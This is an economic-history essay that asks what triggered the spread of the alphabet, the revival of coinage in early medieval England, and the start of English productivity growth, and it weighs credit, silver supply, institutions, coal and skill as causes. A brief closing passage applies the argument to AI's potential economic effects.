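One of the Vai letters that Scribner and Cole reprint is a request for 40 dollars of credit to pay the men who had sawed the writer's timber. The need for credit may also have spread the alphabet across the Mediterranean. Pappa (2019), in *The poster boys of antiquity’s “capitalism” shunning money*, argues that the Phoenicians expanded their trade on credit between the ninth and seventh centuries BC, and that other peoples adopted the script because credit depended on written documents. Pappa therefore sees literacy as part of how the trade worked, whereas earlier scholars had tended to see it as a by-product.

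Pappa (2017), in *You give me letters instead of money*, suggests that merchants used promissory notes, which didn't require coins because debtors could later pay them off in goods valued against a standard such as silver. Suppose a merchant leaves wine in Spain one summer and returns for payment the next. He needs a record of what each buyer owes, and the buyers want to be able to check it. A buyer therefore gains from learning the merchant's letters, and perhaps later from adapting them to his own language.

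The use of promissory notes would explain why a script that had existed for centuries suddenly spread in the eighth and seventh centuries BC. This explanation is mainly institutional, because a promissory note is worthless unless custom or force makes debtors pay. Pappa acknowledges that scholars have not settled the question.

The Greek evidence for it is thin. Hudson's *Did the Phoenicians Introduce the Idea of Interest to Greece and Italy* (1992) reports no mention of moneylending or interest in archaic Greece. The first inscription with information about credit and interest dates from about 435–430 BC, about three centuries after the Greeks adopted the alphabet. Much of the earliest Greek writing consists of dedications, epitaphs and the names of owners or painted figures. Loan notes on papyrus would have rotted, and people can lend without charging interest, so the lack of early records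 is weak evidence against Pappa. In the Independent Media Institute's *Some Myths Regarding the Genesis of Enterprise* (2024), Hudson still holds that Syrian and Phoenician traders brought commercial debt to the Aegean around the eighth century BC.

Credit also doesn't explain why the script that spread was an alphabet. More than a thousand years earlier, Assyrian merchants had conducted trade between Anatolia and the Persian Gulf by letter, using about a hundred cuneiform signs. Grantham attributes the alphabet's success largely to chance. The destruction around 1200 BC ended writing in Greece, in much of Anatolia and at Ugarit, and left the alphabet as the "last script standing" among the trading peoples of the eastern Mediterranean. They carried it west when trade revived. He thinks syllabic scripts were good substitutes for the alphabet, so a syllabary might have spread in much the same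 way if one had survived there.

Grantham attributes the opportunities for this trade to Near Eastern demand for silver, better ships, and iron tools that helped farmers grow enough to sell, rather than to writing. But goods took so long to travel that large-scale trade inevitably involved credit, which merchants could hardly track without records. He therefore sees writing as a precondition for regions to specialise and live by exchange. He favours technology overall, because he thinks major economic breaks usually happen when separate technical advances come together by chance, and less often because new institutions change private incentives. One of the triggers he names, the use of silver as money, is at least partly an institution, though. He and Pappa agree on much of what happened, and differ more over which part of it to call the cause.

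### A forecast from 1500 BC

A forecaster in a Syrian port in 1500 BC could have inferred from the alphabet alone that reading was likely to become easier to learn, since the number of signs in common use had fallen from thousands to about a hundred, and then to about thirty. The forecaster might also have noticed that the decline in signs was nearly over, because a language has only a few dozen distinct sounds.

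No one could have predicted from the alphabet's invention how many people would want to read. Suppose a merchant saves one day of work a year for each trading partner who uses the same script, and will learn the script only if he recovers the time spent learning it within ten years. If a syllabary takes 120 days to learn, he needs 12 such partners. If an alphabet takes 60 days, he needs six. A merchant with ten partners would learn the alphabet but not the syllabary, while a farmer with none would learn neither, however few letters the alphabet had.

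Most people in 1500 BC were in the farmer's position, so the sensible forecast was that writing would remain the work of scribes, and in most places that would have been right for more than seven centuries. A forecaster asked to pick the winning script would probably have chosen cuneiform, which had far more users and texts. No one could have predicted from the alphabet itself that cities would burn around 1200 BC, or that Phoenician ships would later sail to Spain for silver. Better clues would have been the number of private contracts between strangers and whether people other than scribes were learning to write. The Sinai inscriptions may be an early sign that they were, if miners carved them, but scholars still disagree about who did.

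## The return of money: coin finds, silver and law

When Greece regained writing, different people used a different script for new purposes, so we can't tell from that case what the old script had contributed. Money allows a cleaner comparison. People in Britain stopped using coins in the fifth century and began to strike them again in the seventh by much the same method, so something other than the technique must have changed.

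The word "money" covers three things that can exist separately. A unit of account is a measure for stating debts and prices, regardless of what people pay with. Weighed silver is valued by weight, so the recipient has to trust the scales and the purity of the metal. A struck coin carries a stamp that lets people count it instead of weighing it. Mesopotamian scribes recorded debts in silver or barley long before mints existed, and medieval people reckoned 240 pennies to the pound for centuries without a pound coin.

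### Barter, credit and the ruler's share

In 1892 the Austrian economist Carl Menger explained money as a solution to the difficulty of barter. A potter who wants a goat has to find a goatherd who wants pots, a match economists call a double coincidence of wants. Traders who can't find one start to accept goods that are easy to pass on, and eventually they settle on metal. No ruler has to decree the change, and people should become richer because trade is easier.

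The best-known modern example comes from a prisoner-of-war camp. *Coin Reconsidered* (Desan, 2010) retells the 1945 account by R. A. Radford, a former prisoner. The men received similar Red Cross parcels and traded the contents, and within a month they were using cigarettes as currency. Later they tried paper notes backed by food, but the notes lost their value when food ran short, and the men returned to cigarettes. Desan, a legal historian, objects that the camp was a poor model of a society. Guards kept order and the Red Cross supplied free cigarettes of standard size, so the prisoners never had to organise or pay for the conditions that made trade possible. Her objection is fair, but the camp still shows that people can settle on a money without a decree when somebody else keeps the peace.

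The historical record is less favourable to Menger. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Debt* (2011) that economists begin with a fantasy world of barter. Hudson (2025), in *What Are the Origins of the Money We Use Today?*, calls the barter story a myth that textbooks still repeat. Suprinyak and Valeonti (2025), in *Economist's Fables on the Origins of Money*, suggest that economists kept the story because it expressed something about money that they could not easily model formally.

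Araujo, Bignon and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origins of Money*, point out that money usually replaced fairly sophisticated credit, and that the few documented cases of barter followed the collapse of money, as after the fall of Rome and of the Soviet Union. They therefore built a model that compares money with credit. People meet in random pairs, and in each pair only one can make what the other wants. Under credit, record-keepers observe some meetings, and anyone they see refuse to produce loses all future trade. Under money, people produce in return for a coin and can hold only one at a time. A ruler taxes everyone who trades.

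A numerical example shows why the ruler might prefer the less productive system. Suppose a good takes 1 unit of effort to make and is worth 2 to the buyer, and people value 1.1 units next season the same as 1 unit now. A thousand people form 500 pairs each season. If record-keepers observe 30 per cent of these meetings, 150 trades can take place on credit, for a total gain of 150 units. To keep people willing to produce, the ruler has to leave each person at least 0.1 units a season, or 100 in all, so he can take 50.

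Suppose he issues 400 coins instead. A trade needs a buyer with a coin and a seller without one, which happens in 24 per cent of the meetings, so there are only 120 trades. But the ruler has to reward only the 400 people who hold coins, because only they may have produced something to get them. He gives them 40 units and keeps 80. Switching to money reduces the gains from trade by 20 per cent and raises his revenue by 60 per cent, while everyone else's share falls from 100 units to 40.

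In general, let L be the smallest share of meetings that record-keepers must observe for credit to work at all. The ruler prefers money even though credit would create more trade when the share they actually observe lies between

(1 − L²)/4 and ((1 + L)/2)².

L is 0.2 in the example, so the range runs from 24 to 36 per cent. Within it, the ruler prefers money even though credit is better for trade. Below it, money is better for both, and above it, credit is so productive that the ruler prefers it too. Money can therefore spread without making a society richer. Whether it ever did is a historical question, and the history section of the 2022 draft is unwritten.

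### Coinage in Lydia and Greece

*On the Origin of Money* (Araujo, Bignon and colleagues, 2016) reviews the ancient evidence and dates the first coins to between 630 and 580 BC, in what is now western Turkey, where the kingdom of Lydia bordered on Greek cities. Coinage was only loosely a return of money to the Greek world, because the Mycenaean palaces had kept accounts but had no coins.

Further east, there were few problems for coins to solve. Babylonians recorded everyday debts on clay tablets and had laws to enforce repayment more than a thousand years before the first coins. They also used cut pieces of silver. Historians disagree about whether this silver was a general means of payment, but agree that the pieces were too valuable for daily shopping.

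The Lydians struck their first coins from electrum, a natural mixture of gold and silver found in a nearby river. The mixture varies, so two lumps of equal weight can differ in value. This variation could have encouraged coinage, because a stamp that the king promised to honour would have spared traders a difficult test of the metal, but only if they trusted the promise.

Historians have proposed that rulers struck coins to pay mercenaries, to collect taxes or to display their power. Graeber favoured soldiers' pay. In his account, a king gives coins to his soldiers and then demands coins in tax, so every household has to sell something to get them, and a market grows up around the army. The numismatist Colin Kraay noted in 1964 that few states struck many small coins, which suggests that the states weren't trying to help shoppers. François Velde has since shown that the earliest series did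 include several denominations, which he thinks people probably used in trade, so the denominations do not settle why rulers struck coins.

The material explanation begins with silver. Grantham stresses Near Eastern demand for the metal, which helps to explain why ships went as far as Spain. It doesn't explain why anyone stamped the silver, since merchants had been weighing it for centuries.

Egypt is a useful comparison because it knew of coins but largely did without them. In the 2016 draft, Araujo and colleagues describe an economy that measured value in grain and made payments through transfers between accounts. Egypt began minting in volume only after Alexander the Great invaded in 332 BC, some two and a half centuries after Lydia. The new government needed far more revenue, partly to build Alexandria, and its governor Cleomenes took gold and silver from the priests. Since the metal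 was already in the country, the government's need for revenue is a more likely trigger than the supply of metal, though the conquest changed much else at the same time. Egyptians also went on paying some taxes by bank transfer, so coins did not simply replace an inferior system.

### How Britain lost its coins

The late Roman state paid its soldiers and officials with a gold coin, the *solidus*, and ordinary people bought food with a copper one, the *nummus*. According to Desan, one solidus bought 200 pounds of pork, and 36 nummi bought a single pound. Regular shipments of coin to Britain ended around 407, when the usurper Constantine III took the mobile army to the Continent. Peter Spufford, a historian of medieval money quoted by Desan, dates the end of coin as a means of exchange there to about 435. Many coins survived as jewellery, gifts or compensation for injury.

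Scholars often use coin finds to date the end of Roman Britain, and *Coinage and Collapse?* (Walton and Moorhead, 2016) reviews this evidence. A coin's design shows roughly when it was struck, but not when it was lost, and coins can circulate for decades after the supply of new ones stops. A few bronze coins struck as late as about 435 reached Britain, probably with individual travellers. *The End of Roman Pottery Production in Southern Britain* (2016) argues that at least a partial money economy may have lasted into the second quarter of the fifth century. Moving the end of coin use by a few decades would hardly change the gap of about two centuries before money returned.

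Lost skill does not explain why people in Britain gave up coins. A hoard buried at Hoxne in Suffolk in the early fifth century includes 428 copies of official silver coins. Across the Channel, Franks and other new rulers took over Roman mints and kept them running. The final step in making a coin, striking a disc between two dies, was not difficult. Naismith explains in *Making Money in the Early Middle Ages* that most of the skill went into preparing a disc of the right alloy, weight and size. The goldsmiths who made the jewellery buried at Sutton Hoo could surely have learned to do this.

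A shortage of metal is a better explanation for the loss of coinage in Britain. Around the end of Roman rule, people there clipped silver from the edges of their coins, as they might if little new silver was arriving. But Rome's departure also removed the government that had spent and taxed in coin, so we can't tell from this loss alone whether metal or taxation mattered more.

Gaul helps to separate them, because its new rulers still had mints and gold. Spufford found that gold still fell out of everyday use as the Roman tax system fell apart. Frankish kings hoarded it, gave it away as treasure and used it in political bargains, but they no longer spent it on soldiers and officials, so it didn't return to taxpayers. Trade also drained gold eastwards, so the supply of metal was part of the problem. But Desan observes that the solidus came to mean a weight of gold just as it failed as currency.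 This is strong evidence that metal and minting skill were not enough to keep money in circulation.

### Silver before pennies

English mints struck some gold coins earlier in the seventh century, but coinage revived on a large scale only with silver pennies, from about 660. According to the University of Oxford, recorded finds include about 7,000 pennies from 660–750, roughly as many as from the rest of the Anglo-Saxon era. Historians had suggested several sources for the silver, including Roman scrap and a newly opened mine at Melle, in western France. Jane Kershaw and her colleagues tested these ideas on 49 coins struck between 660 and 820 in England, the Netherlands and the eastern part of the Frankish kingdom.

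The researchers used a laser to remove microscopic samples, then measured traces of gold and the proportions of lead isotopes, which differ between ores. Gold also helps identify the silver's source, because the usual way of refining silver, by melting it with lead, does not remove the gold. The coins from before 750 typically contained between 0.6 and 2 per cent gold, far more than silver from Melle, and their lead matched that of Byzantine silver from the eastern Mediterranean. Some contained so much gold that their silver had probably come from melted gilded plate.

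This finding undermines the idea that new silver triggered the revival. Byzantine plate had probably reached northern Europe in the sixth and early seventh centuries, and by the time the pennies appeared, trade across the Mediterranean had declined. "Elites in England and Francia were almost certainly sitting on this silver already," Rory Naismith, a member of the team, says in Archaeology Magazine's *Recycled Byzantine Silver Drove 7th-Century Trade* (2024). Early in the seventh century, the owners of just over 10 kilograms of Byzantine silver, enough for about 10,000 pennies, chose to bury it in the ship at Sutton Hoo. A shortage of silver might explain why nobody struck coins in 500, but it can't easily explain the last few decades of the gap.

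Desan thinks political authority made the difference. In her account, Anglo-Saxon kings turned coin into money by stating debts and taxes in it, accepting it as payment and letting people pass it on in the meantime. Her later book, as described in Law and History Review, gives a simple version. Suppose every family owes its chief a sheep at harvest. He needs one early, so he takes it from one family and gives them a token in return. They can trade the token to a neighbour for grain, and the neighbour can give it to the chief at harvest instead of a sheep. The token is valuable to every family because each owes the chief a sheep.

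Some English evidence fits this order of events. The laws of King Æthelberht of Kent, from about 600, already set compensation for injuries in shillings, so England had a unit of account long before silver pennies. The pennies fit less well. They didn't usually carry kings' names until the middle of the eighth century, about ninety years after the revival began. A king could control a mint without putting his name on its coins, but we can't assume that kings controlled these mints. The pennies also spread through several kingdoms on both sides of the North Sea at about the same time, which suggests that trade was at least as important as any one ruler's law. New trading settlements, a wealthier Church and the effects of plague may also have given the owners of silver plate reasons to melt it. On the present evidence, silver was a precondition and the trigger was a new reason to spend it,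 but it isn't clear whose reason came first.

### Charlemagne's penny and the new mines

Once minting had resumed, the supply of silver did limit it. From about 710, English moneyers added more and more copper to their pennies. The ratio of gold to silver in the coins stayed steady, so the moneyers were probably stretching the old stock rather than adding silver from a new source. Minting in England contracted after about 735. Fine silver coins with very little gold in them appeared around 750, which suggests fresh silver from Melle.

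But the new silver spread unevenly until 793, when Charlemagne reformed the coinage and made the penny heavier. After that, low-gold silver appeared in coins from every part of the region studied. Miners had been working Melle since the late seventh century, so the mine alone does not explain such a fast change, but a decision by Charlemagne's government probably does. His grandson Charles the Bald did something similar in 864, when he gave each count with a mint five pounds of silver to start a recoinage.

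The metal evidence is limited because forty-nine coins are a small sample of an enormous output, and melting mixes metal from different places. Refining also adds lead. Five pennies of King Offa of Mercia match British lead ores, but their low gold content suggests that most of the silver came from the Continent, so English refiners had probably used local lead. Measuring both gold and lead reduces the risk of mistaking the source of the lead for the source of the silver.

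The number of mints is an unreliable guide to the amount of coin. The University of St Andrews' *Pocket Change* (2017) counts 146 places in western Europe that struck coins between 850 and 900, and 128 in the next fifty years, after which the number rose steeply. Many of the 146 were short-lived mints from late in Charles the Bald's reign. Coins were awkward for small purchases even where they were plentiful. Naismith notes in *The Social Significance of Monetization in the Early Middle Ages* that most people in western Europe would have used only gold or silver coins, with no equivalent of Roman copper coins for small change.

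The case for silver is strongest in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, when coin became much more common. Spufford's *Money and Its Use in Medieval Europe* (1988) connects the change with rich new mines, above all at Freiberg in Saxony, where miners found silver in the 1160s. More peasants could then pay rent in coin instead of grain or labour, and governments could collect taxes and hire people with it. But institutions still determined whether silver became coin. Suppose a mint strikes 240 pennies from a pound of silver, keeps 12 as a fee and returns 228. A merchant will bring his silver only if the 228 pennies are worth more to him than the pound of raw metal.

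Desan treats such fees as a measure of how much more people valued coin than the metal in it, and she attributes the extra value to the government's spending and accepting coin. Part of that value could equally come from not having to weigh and test silver, which is closer to Menger's explanation. Under either explanation, a new mine gives the mint more metal, but people will pay to have it made into coin only if they want coin.

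### Did money raise growth?

The Mediterranean economy expanded after coinage appeared, so coins could have been a cause. Grantham thinks the classical economy at its peak was almost as large as western Europe's on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. His evidence, which does not depend on coins, includes many small Roman towns, mass-produced tableware and dumps with tens of thousands of discarded jars. In the more fertile parts of southern Britain and northern Gaul, the countryside was as densely populated as in the late seventeenth century, and skeletons from the two periods show no significant difference in body size.

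This is good evidence of a large economy, but it does not show what coins contributed. Iron tools, better ships and alphabetic writing spread in the same centuries, and Phoenician merchants had already expanded their trade without coins. Egypt and Babylonia had also supported large populations for millennia without them. At most, the evidence suggests that coins may have helped an expansion that had other causes.

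Coin finds in Britain show how much people used coin, not how much they produced, so using them to measure the effect of coin on output would be circular. A hoard can even be a sign of trouble, since its owner never came back for it. The boom in pennies also faded within a century, so it doesn't count as a transition in its own right. Alpine ice holds an independent record of pollution from metalworking, and researchers had linked a rise in that pollution in the late seventh century to mining at Melle. The coin analysis shows that Melle did not supply the first pennies around the North Sea, so a rise in mining there could not explain them.

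A better test would compare districts that adopted coins early with similar districts that adopted them late, using the number of farms, the size of houses and the health of skeletons. If Malthus was right, most of any gain would appear as a larger population rather than higher incomes. The model of Araujo and colleagues also suggests that palaces and treasure can be misleading evidence of prosperity. In the example above, the ruler's revenue rose by 60 per cent while the gains from trade fell, and an archaeologist who found his new palace could easily conclude that the whole economy had grown richer.

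### Two centuries of disuse

A forecaster in Kent in 600 could have seen nearly everything that a coinage needed. Frankish mints were working across the Channel, English nobles owned silver plate, and the king's laws stated compensation in shillings. The forecaster could have concluded that minting was possible, but not when it would begin. The technique had been available throughout the gap and had hardly changed, so a forecast based on improvements in dies or furnaces would have missed the revival.

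The number of people who needed coin would have been more informative. Signs of this need included foreign merchants in the ports, taxes or fines payable only in coin, and lords who wanted to buy things they couldn't get with gifts or land. Silver plate could not start the revival, but once its owners had a reason to melt it, minting could expand quickly without a new mine. A long period of disuse is therefore weak evidence that adoption will be slow when it comes. In England the stock of silver lasted about two generations before debasement became severe, and a forecaster who projected the early surge forward would have been wrong by the 730s.

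## The Industrial Revolution: wages, rents and productivity in England

English records of wages, prices and rents survive from the thirteenth century onwards, so historians can estimate when the economy began to grow. The date matters because the leading explanations of the Industrial Revolution imply different ones.

### The rival explanations

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) attributes England's sustained growth to the political settlement that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and limited the power of later monarchs. If this is right, property and credit should have become safer soon after 1688, and growth should have depended on that change.

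The economic historian Robert Allen attributed the Industrial Revolution to England's high wages and cheap fuel. Suppose a machine saves 100 days of labour a year. In England, where a day's labour costs 1 shilling and the machine costs 60 shillings a year to own and fuel, its owner gains 40 shillings a year. Where labour costs half as much and fuel is more expensive, the machine might save 50 shillings but cost 80, so nobody would buy it and few people would bother to invent it. Allen's theory therefore holds only if England had high wages and a large coal industry before the textile machines and steam engines of the eighteenth century.

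Mokyr credits a culture of useful knowledge, in which scholars studied practical problems and craftsmen learned to measure and experiment. The economist Deirdre McCloskey credits a new respect for commerce, which made trading and inventing honourable ways to get rich. In *Bourgeois Equality: How Ideas, Not Capital or Institutions, Enriched the World* (2016), she argues that many societies had savings and enforceable property rights but never industrialised. Mokyr and McCloskey both expect attitudes to change before growth begins, but neither theory gives a precise date.

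### Property and credit around 1688

No court can force a king to repay his debts, so he has to persuade lenders that he will. Suppose he owes £110,000, and a good reputation with lenders is worth £20,000 a year. If he discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, his reputation is worth £200,000, so he repays. In a war that threatens his throne, he may value each year only half as much as the one before. His reputation is then worth £20,000, so he defaults. North and Weingast argued that rulers therefore need to be bound by rules they can't change alone, because protecting their reputation isn't enough reason to repay when they most need money.

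The early Stuart kings fit this description. In 1617 the Crown spent £486,000 and took in £450,000, and it had been covering such gaps by selling the land that provided much of its income. It also demanded loans under threat. In 1604–5 it borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 it still owed £20,363 of it. After 1688 the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented owners of wealth, to change the terms of its agreements. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. England was at war with France for most of those years, so the government had more reason to borrow, but earlier kings had also wanted money and couldn't get it on acceptable terms.

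But better public credit doesn't show that private property had become safer. The economic historian Gregory Clark tested whether it had in a 1996 study, which Cox (2016) summarises in *Property Rights*. A buyer who fears confiscation will pay less for a field. A field that brings in £5 a year and sells for £100 has a rate of return of 5 per cent, but if buyers want an extra percentage point for the risk, the price falls to about £83. Safer property should therefore lower rates of return. Clark collected the returns on land, houses, tithes, private bonds and other assets held by charities from 1540 to 1837, and found no link with political events in the seventeenth century. He concluded that "nothing special happened in 1688" for most private investors, because property had been secure since at least 1600 and probably much longer.

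Stephen Quinn's study, also described by Cox, found that interest rates on private debt seem to have risen after the Glorious Revolution. But Quinn used only one London banker's accounts, and heavy government borrowing could have raised private rates even if property had become safer. Clark's evidence is broader, so it weakens North and Weingast's argument more.

Cox still thinks 1688 mattered for some kinds of property. The common-law courts had protected ordinary property reasonably well since the thirteenth century, so he would not expect a general improvement. But courtiers had competed with Parliament to grant rights to develop property, and other royal courts had competed to hear disputes over foreign trade. He calls the Revolution a watershed in both areas. Cox (2012) had already pointed out that some other series change sharply. We would learn little about changes of this kind from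 a charity's rent on an old farm.

Scholars also disagree about how new the settlement was. Murrell's *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development* (2009) contrasts North and Weingast's idea of deliberate design with Friedrich Hayek's view that the changes summed up what had already evolved. Koyama's *Political and Institutional Development in England* (2026) traces Parliament to the Middle Ages and notes similar developments elsewhere in Europe. It cites research finding that, by the eighteenth century, England was the only European country to combine a strong state with strong limits on its ruler. If that combination was what mattered, it may have taken centuries to develop. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* gives the much simpler popular version of the theory, which still credits 1688 with making industrialisation possible.

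### Separating productivity from population

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates when English productivity began to rise, using data from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a misleading measure of productivity because they also depend on how many workers there are. After a plague, the survivors have more land each and employers compete for them, so wages rise even if nobody has learned to farm better.

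In the simplest version of their model,

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log labour,

where α measures how strongly extra workers push down wages when the amount of land is fixed. The researchers estimated α from the Black Death of 1348, which killed about a third of the population for reasons unrelated to English productivity. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. The comparison gave an α of 0.70.

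With α known, they could calculate productivity from wages and population. If the population doubles and productivity stays the same, an α of 0.70 implies that wages fall by about 38 per cent. If wages fall by only 20 per cent, productivity must have risen by about 30 per cent. They could repeat this calculation for every decade.

The English population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered, and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which would be very unlikely if productivity had grown much in between. After that, England could support more people at a given wage than before.

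Bouscasse and colleagues estimated growth in productivity with increasingly detailed models:

| Model | Before 1600, per decade | 1600 to about 1800, per decade | After about 1810, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land allowed to matter less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last row. At 2 per cent a decade, productivity rises by about half in two centuries. If people also worked more days each year, as some historians think, the last two rates become 3 and 6 per cent, but the starting date stays the same.

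The date is less certain than the paper's headline suggests. The year 1600 is the single most likely starting point, but in the simplest model the chance that growth began before 1640 is only 59 per cent, and the chance that it began before 1680 is 73 per cent. The probability of 1600 is higher in the more detailed models. All the models assume one sudden change between 1550 and 1800, so they can be used to date such a change but not to show that it was sudden. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also compatible with the 0.4 per cent a decade implied by Kremer's population figures, so it doesn't settle whether world growth rose smoothly or in a step.

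The method also assumes that workers were paid what their labour added to output. If employers gradually lost their power to hold wages down, the model would count the resulting rise in wages as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues expect this bias to be small because the change was slow.

Other scholars give different dates. Clark's own productivity series was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, although one version had an error that created a large false drop in the 1540s. Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors found slow growth in income per person from 1270. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi provide the most useful support for 1600. They studied occupations and found that the share of workers in farming began a long decline at about that time.

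### Growth before the Revolution

In the simplest model, productivity rose by 34 per cent between 1600 and 1680. It grew by 3.2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 per cent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 per cent from 1680 to 1810. Growth began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and hardly sped up after it, so the Revolution is unlikely to have triggered it.

The settlement could still have been a precondition for growth to continue. North and Weingast acknowledged that the English economy was already expanding, but argued that the constraints on the Crown had to change for development to go on. Earlier booms had faded, and this one might have too. Bouscasse and colleagues found that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so England needed more than a century to recover half the people it lost in a plague. Kremer's simple model assumes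 that population adjusts immediately. If it adjusted as slowly as Bouscasse and colleagues found, even modest progress could keep wages high for centuries before population growth wore the gains away, so someone in 1700 could not have told from wages alone whether a transition had begun.

Earlier institutional changes fit the timing of English growth better. Serfdom collapsed after the Black Death, when landlords had to compete for workers. In the 1530s Henry VIII confiscated the monasteries' land, and much of it was later sold. Allen argued in an earlier book that by the sixteenth century small farmers (yeomen) had secure enough rights to their land to make improvements worthwhile. Institutions may therefore have started English growth even if Parliament's victory in 1688 did not.

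But printing, skilled refugees and overseas trade also fit the timing. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of trade. Productivity in these models, like Kremer's A, includes institutions as well as tools. The figures therefore narrow the search for a cause to the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, but they don't identify it.

Bouscasse and colleagues think the order of events supports Marx's view that economic change drove the political revolutions. In 2005, Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson proposed a compromise in which Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then won secure property rights through the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. In this account, growth partly produced the institutions, which then helped to sustain it.

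### High wages, mechanical skill and coal

Early growth is consistent with Allen's theory, which uses seventeenth-century progress to explain why English wages were high by the eighteenth. But it doesn't show that high wages led people to build machines. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda tested that claim in 2023 by comparing English counties, in work Voth reviews in *Culture and the Great Escape*. Counties with low wages in 1760 tended to have more textile workers later, the opposite of what one might expect from Allen's argument. Craftsmen's mechanical skills strongly predicted industry, while literacy, access to capital and nearness to coal did not.

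This is good evidence that skill affected where industry developed in England, but weaker evidence against Allen's theory, which compares countries. Wages in an English county could be lower than in neighbouring counties and still higher than in France. The measure of skill is also indirect. Kelly and colleagues used the 1851 census, taken long after the first textile factories opened, to find where people with advanced mechanical skills had been born.

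Voth and his co-authors found support for both Allen and Mokyr in the spread of threshing machines during the Napoleonic Wars. More than one in ten Englishmen of working age were away fighting, and the navy took more men from some districts than others. Farmers adopted the machines faster where labour was scarcer, as Allen would expect. They also did so where there were more apprentices in mechanical trades, as Mokyr would expect, because local mechanics made it easier to get a machine built and repaired. This helps explain why farmers adopted the machines, but not where the original inventions came from.

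The effect of coal also depended on what people could do with it. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, compared the sizes of European cities from 1300 to 1900. Before 1750, cities near coalfields grew no faster than others, but after 1750 they grew substantially faster. People might have looked harder for coal near cities that were already growing, so Fernihough and O'Rourke also used nearness to rocks from the Carboniferous period, when much of Europe's coal formed, because cities could not have affected where those rocks were.

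Coal was available for centuries without setting off an industrial revolution, so it was a precondition at most. The most likely trigger was the technology that turned coal's heat into motion and made coal useful in industry. In an earlier version of their paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke attributed around 60 per cent of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900 to coal. But it is hard to tell from a comparison of cities whether growth was new or had moved towards the coalfields from elsewhere. Clark and David Jacks estimated what would have happened without British coal, and concluded that it added very little to national growth. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* describes their findings as admittedly speculative. Coal could have determined where factories were built even if it had less effect on how fast Britain as a whole grew.

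### How steam loosened the limit of land

The strongest argument for coal's importance is that it removed the limit that land set on the energy supply. Before steam engines, most power came from plants, which needed fields or forests to grow, but a mine needs very little land for the energy it yields.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent increase in land raised output by 0.54 per cent before industrialisation, but by only 0.29 per cent by 1860. At those values, doubling labour and capital on the same land would have raised output by 38 per cent before industrialisation and by 64 per cent in 1860.

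Their evidence comes from rents. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and its capital also grew very quickly. If land had remained as important as before, it would have become extremely scarce and rents would have soared, but they rose only modestly. The rent figures come from Clark, who found in *Land rental values and the agrarian economy* (2002) that income shifted rapidly from wages to landowners around 1600 and 1800. Land may therefore have become scarcer for a time before it became less important.

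This shift explains why estimated productivity growth after 1810 drops from 16 to 5 per cent a decade in the preferred model. The lower estimate does not mean that technology mattered less, because steam power is one of the main reasons land became less important. The researchers say that whether such a change counts as productivity depends on how detailed the model is. They calculate that, with productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade, wages would eventually settle at about four times their no-growth level if land kept its old importance, and about 18 times if land mattered only as much as in 1860.

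The model holds the importance of land fixed until the 1760s, but it may have begun to fall earlier. According to energy estimates by the historian E. A. Wrigley, which Bouscasse and colleagues reprint, coal supplied about 11 per cent of energy in England and Wales in 1560, 50 per cent in 1700 and 92 per cent in 1850. If coal was already reducing the need for woodland in the seventeenth century, some of the productivity growth after 1600 may have been an early part of the shift away from land.

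The same argument applies to artificial intelligence if labour, rather than land, is the input that can't be expanded quickly. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by two-thirds of 1 per cent. Doubling everything except labour then raises output by 26 per cent. If machines take over enough work to reduce the effect of that 1 per cent increase in labour to one-third of 1 per cent, the same doubling raises output by 59 per cent.

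For AI to have this effect, it would have to produce a large share of everything people buy, with little labour anywhere in its supply chain. That chain includes chips, data centres and power stations, so a program that replaces office workers is still limited by labour if thousands of electricians have to build its data centre. A forecaster could measure how much of the cost of AI services goes to wages at every stage and whether that share is falling. In England the corresponding sign was that rents rose much more slowly than output. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s so far, which suggests that no comparable shift has yet reached the whole economy.

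The comparison between land and labour is imperfect. People do many more kinds of work than land does, including work that customers may want a person to do, so labour could be harder to replace. New machines also take time to build, even if the software improves quickly. We also can't use the English case to predict what would happen to wages. Real wages there fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity grew. Economists call this period Engels' Pause, and people discussing automation often cite it as a warning that owners of capital may take most of the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall in wages mainly to rapid population growth, which AI would not be expected to cause.

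### Which cultural claims can be tested

Voth points out that faster invention could not bring lasting prosperity in a Malthusian economy, so explaining British inventiveness only partly explains the Industrial Revolution. He also notes that there was only one first industrialization, so it is hard to use statistics to determine why it happened in Britain.

Culture is especially hard to test as a cause because its effects are indirect, it usually changes slowly, and its traits occur together. Societies with small families, for example, also tend to be individualistic, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Neighbouring countries share much of their culture, so ten European countries provide far fewer than ten independent cases.

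Mokyr's broadest claims have all these problems. He argues that Europe's many rival states let scholars with unpopular ideas move elsewhere, while a shared culture let those ideas travel. This is plausible, but there is no otherwise identical Europe without the rivalry to compare it with. It is also unclear how to measure whether British scientists and craftsmen worked together more closely than French ones. Mokyr can point to people who did both kinds of work, such as the chemist Humphry Davy, who designed a safety lamp for miners. But historians who have studied the English Midlands found that local businessmen mostly treated science as entertainment, and that the partnership of Watt and Boulton was highly unusual.

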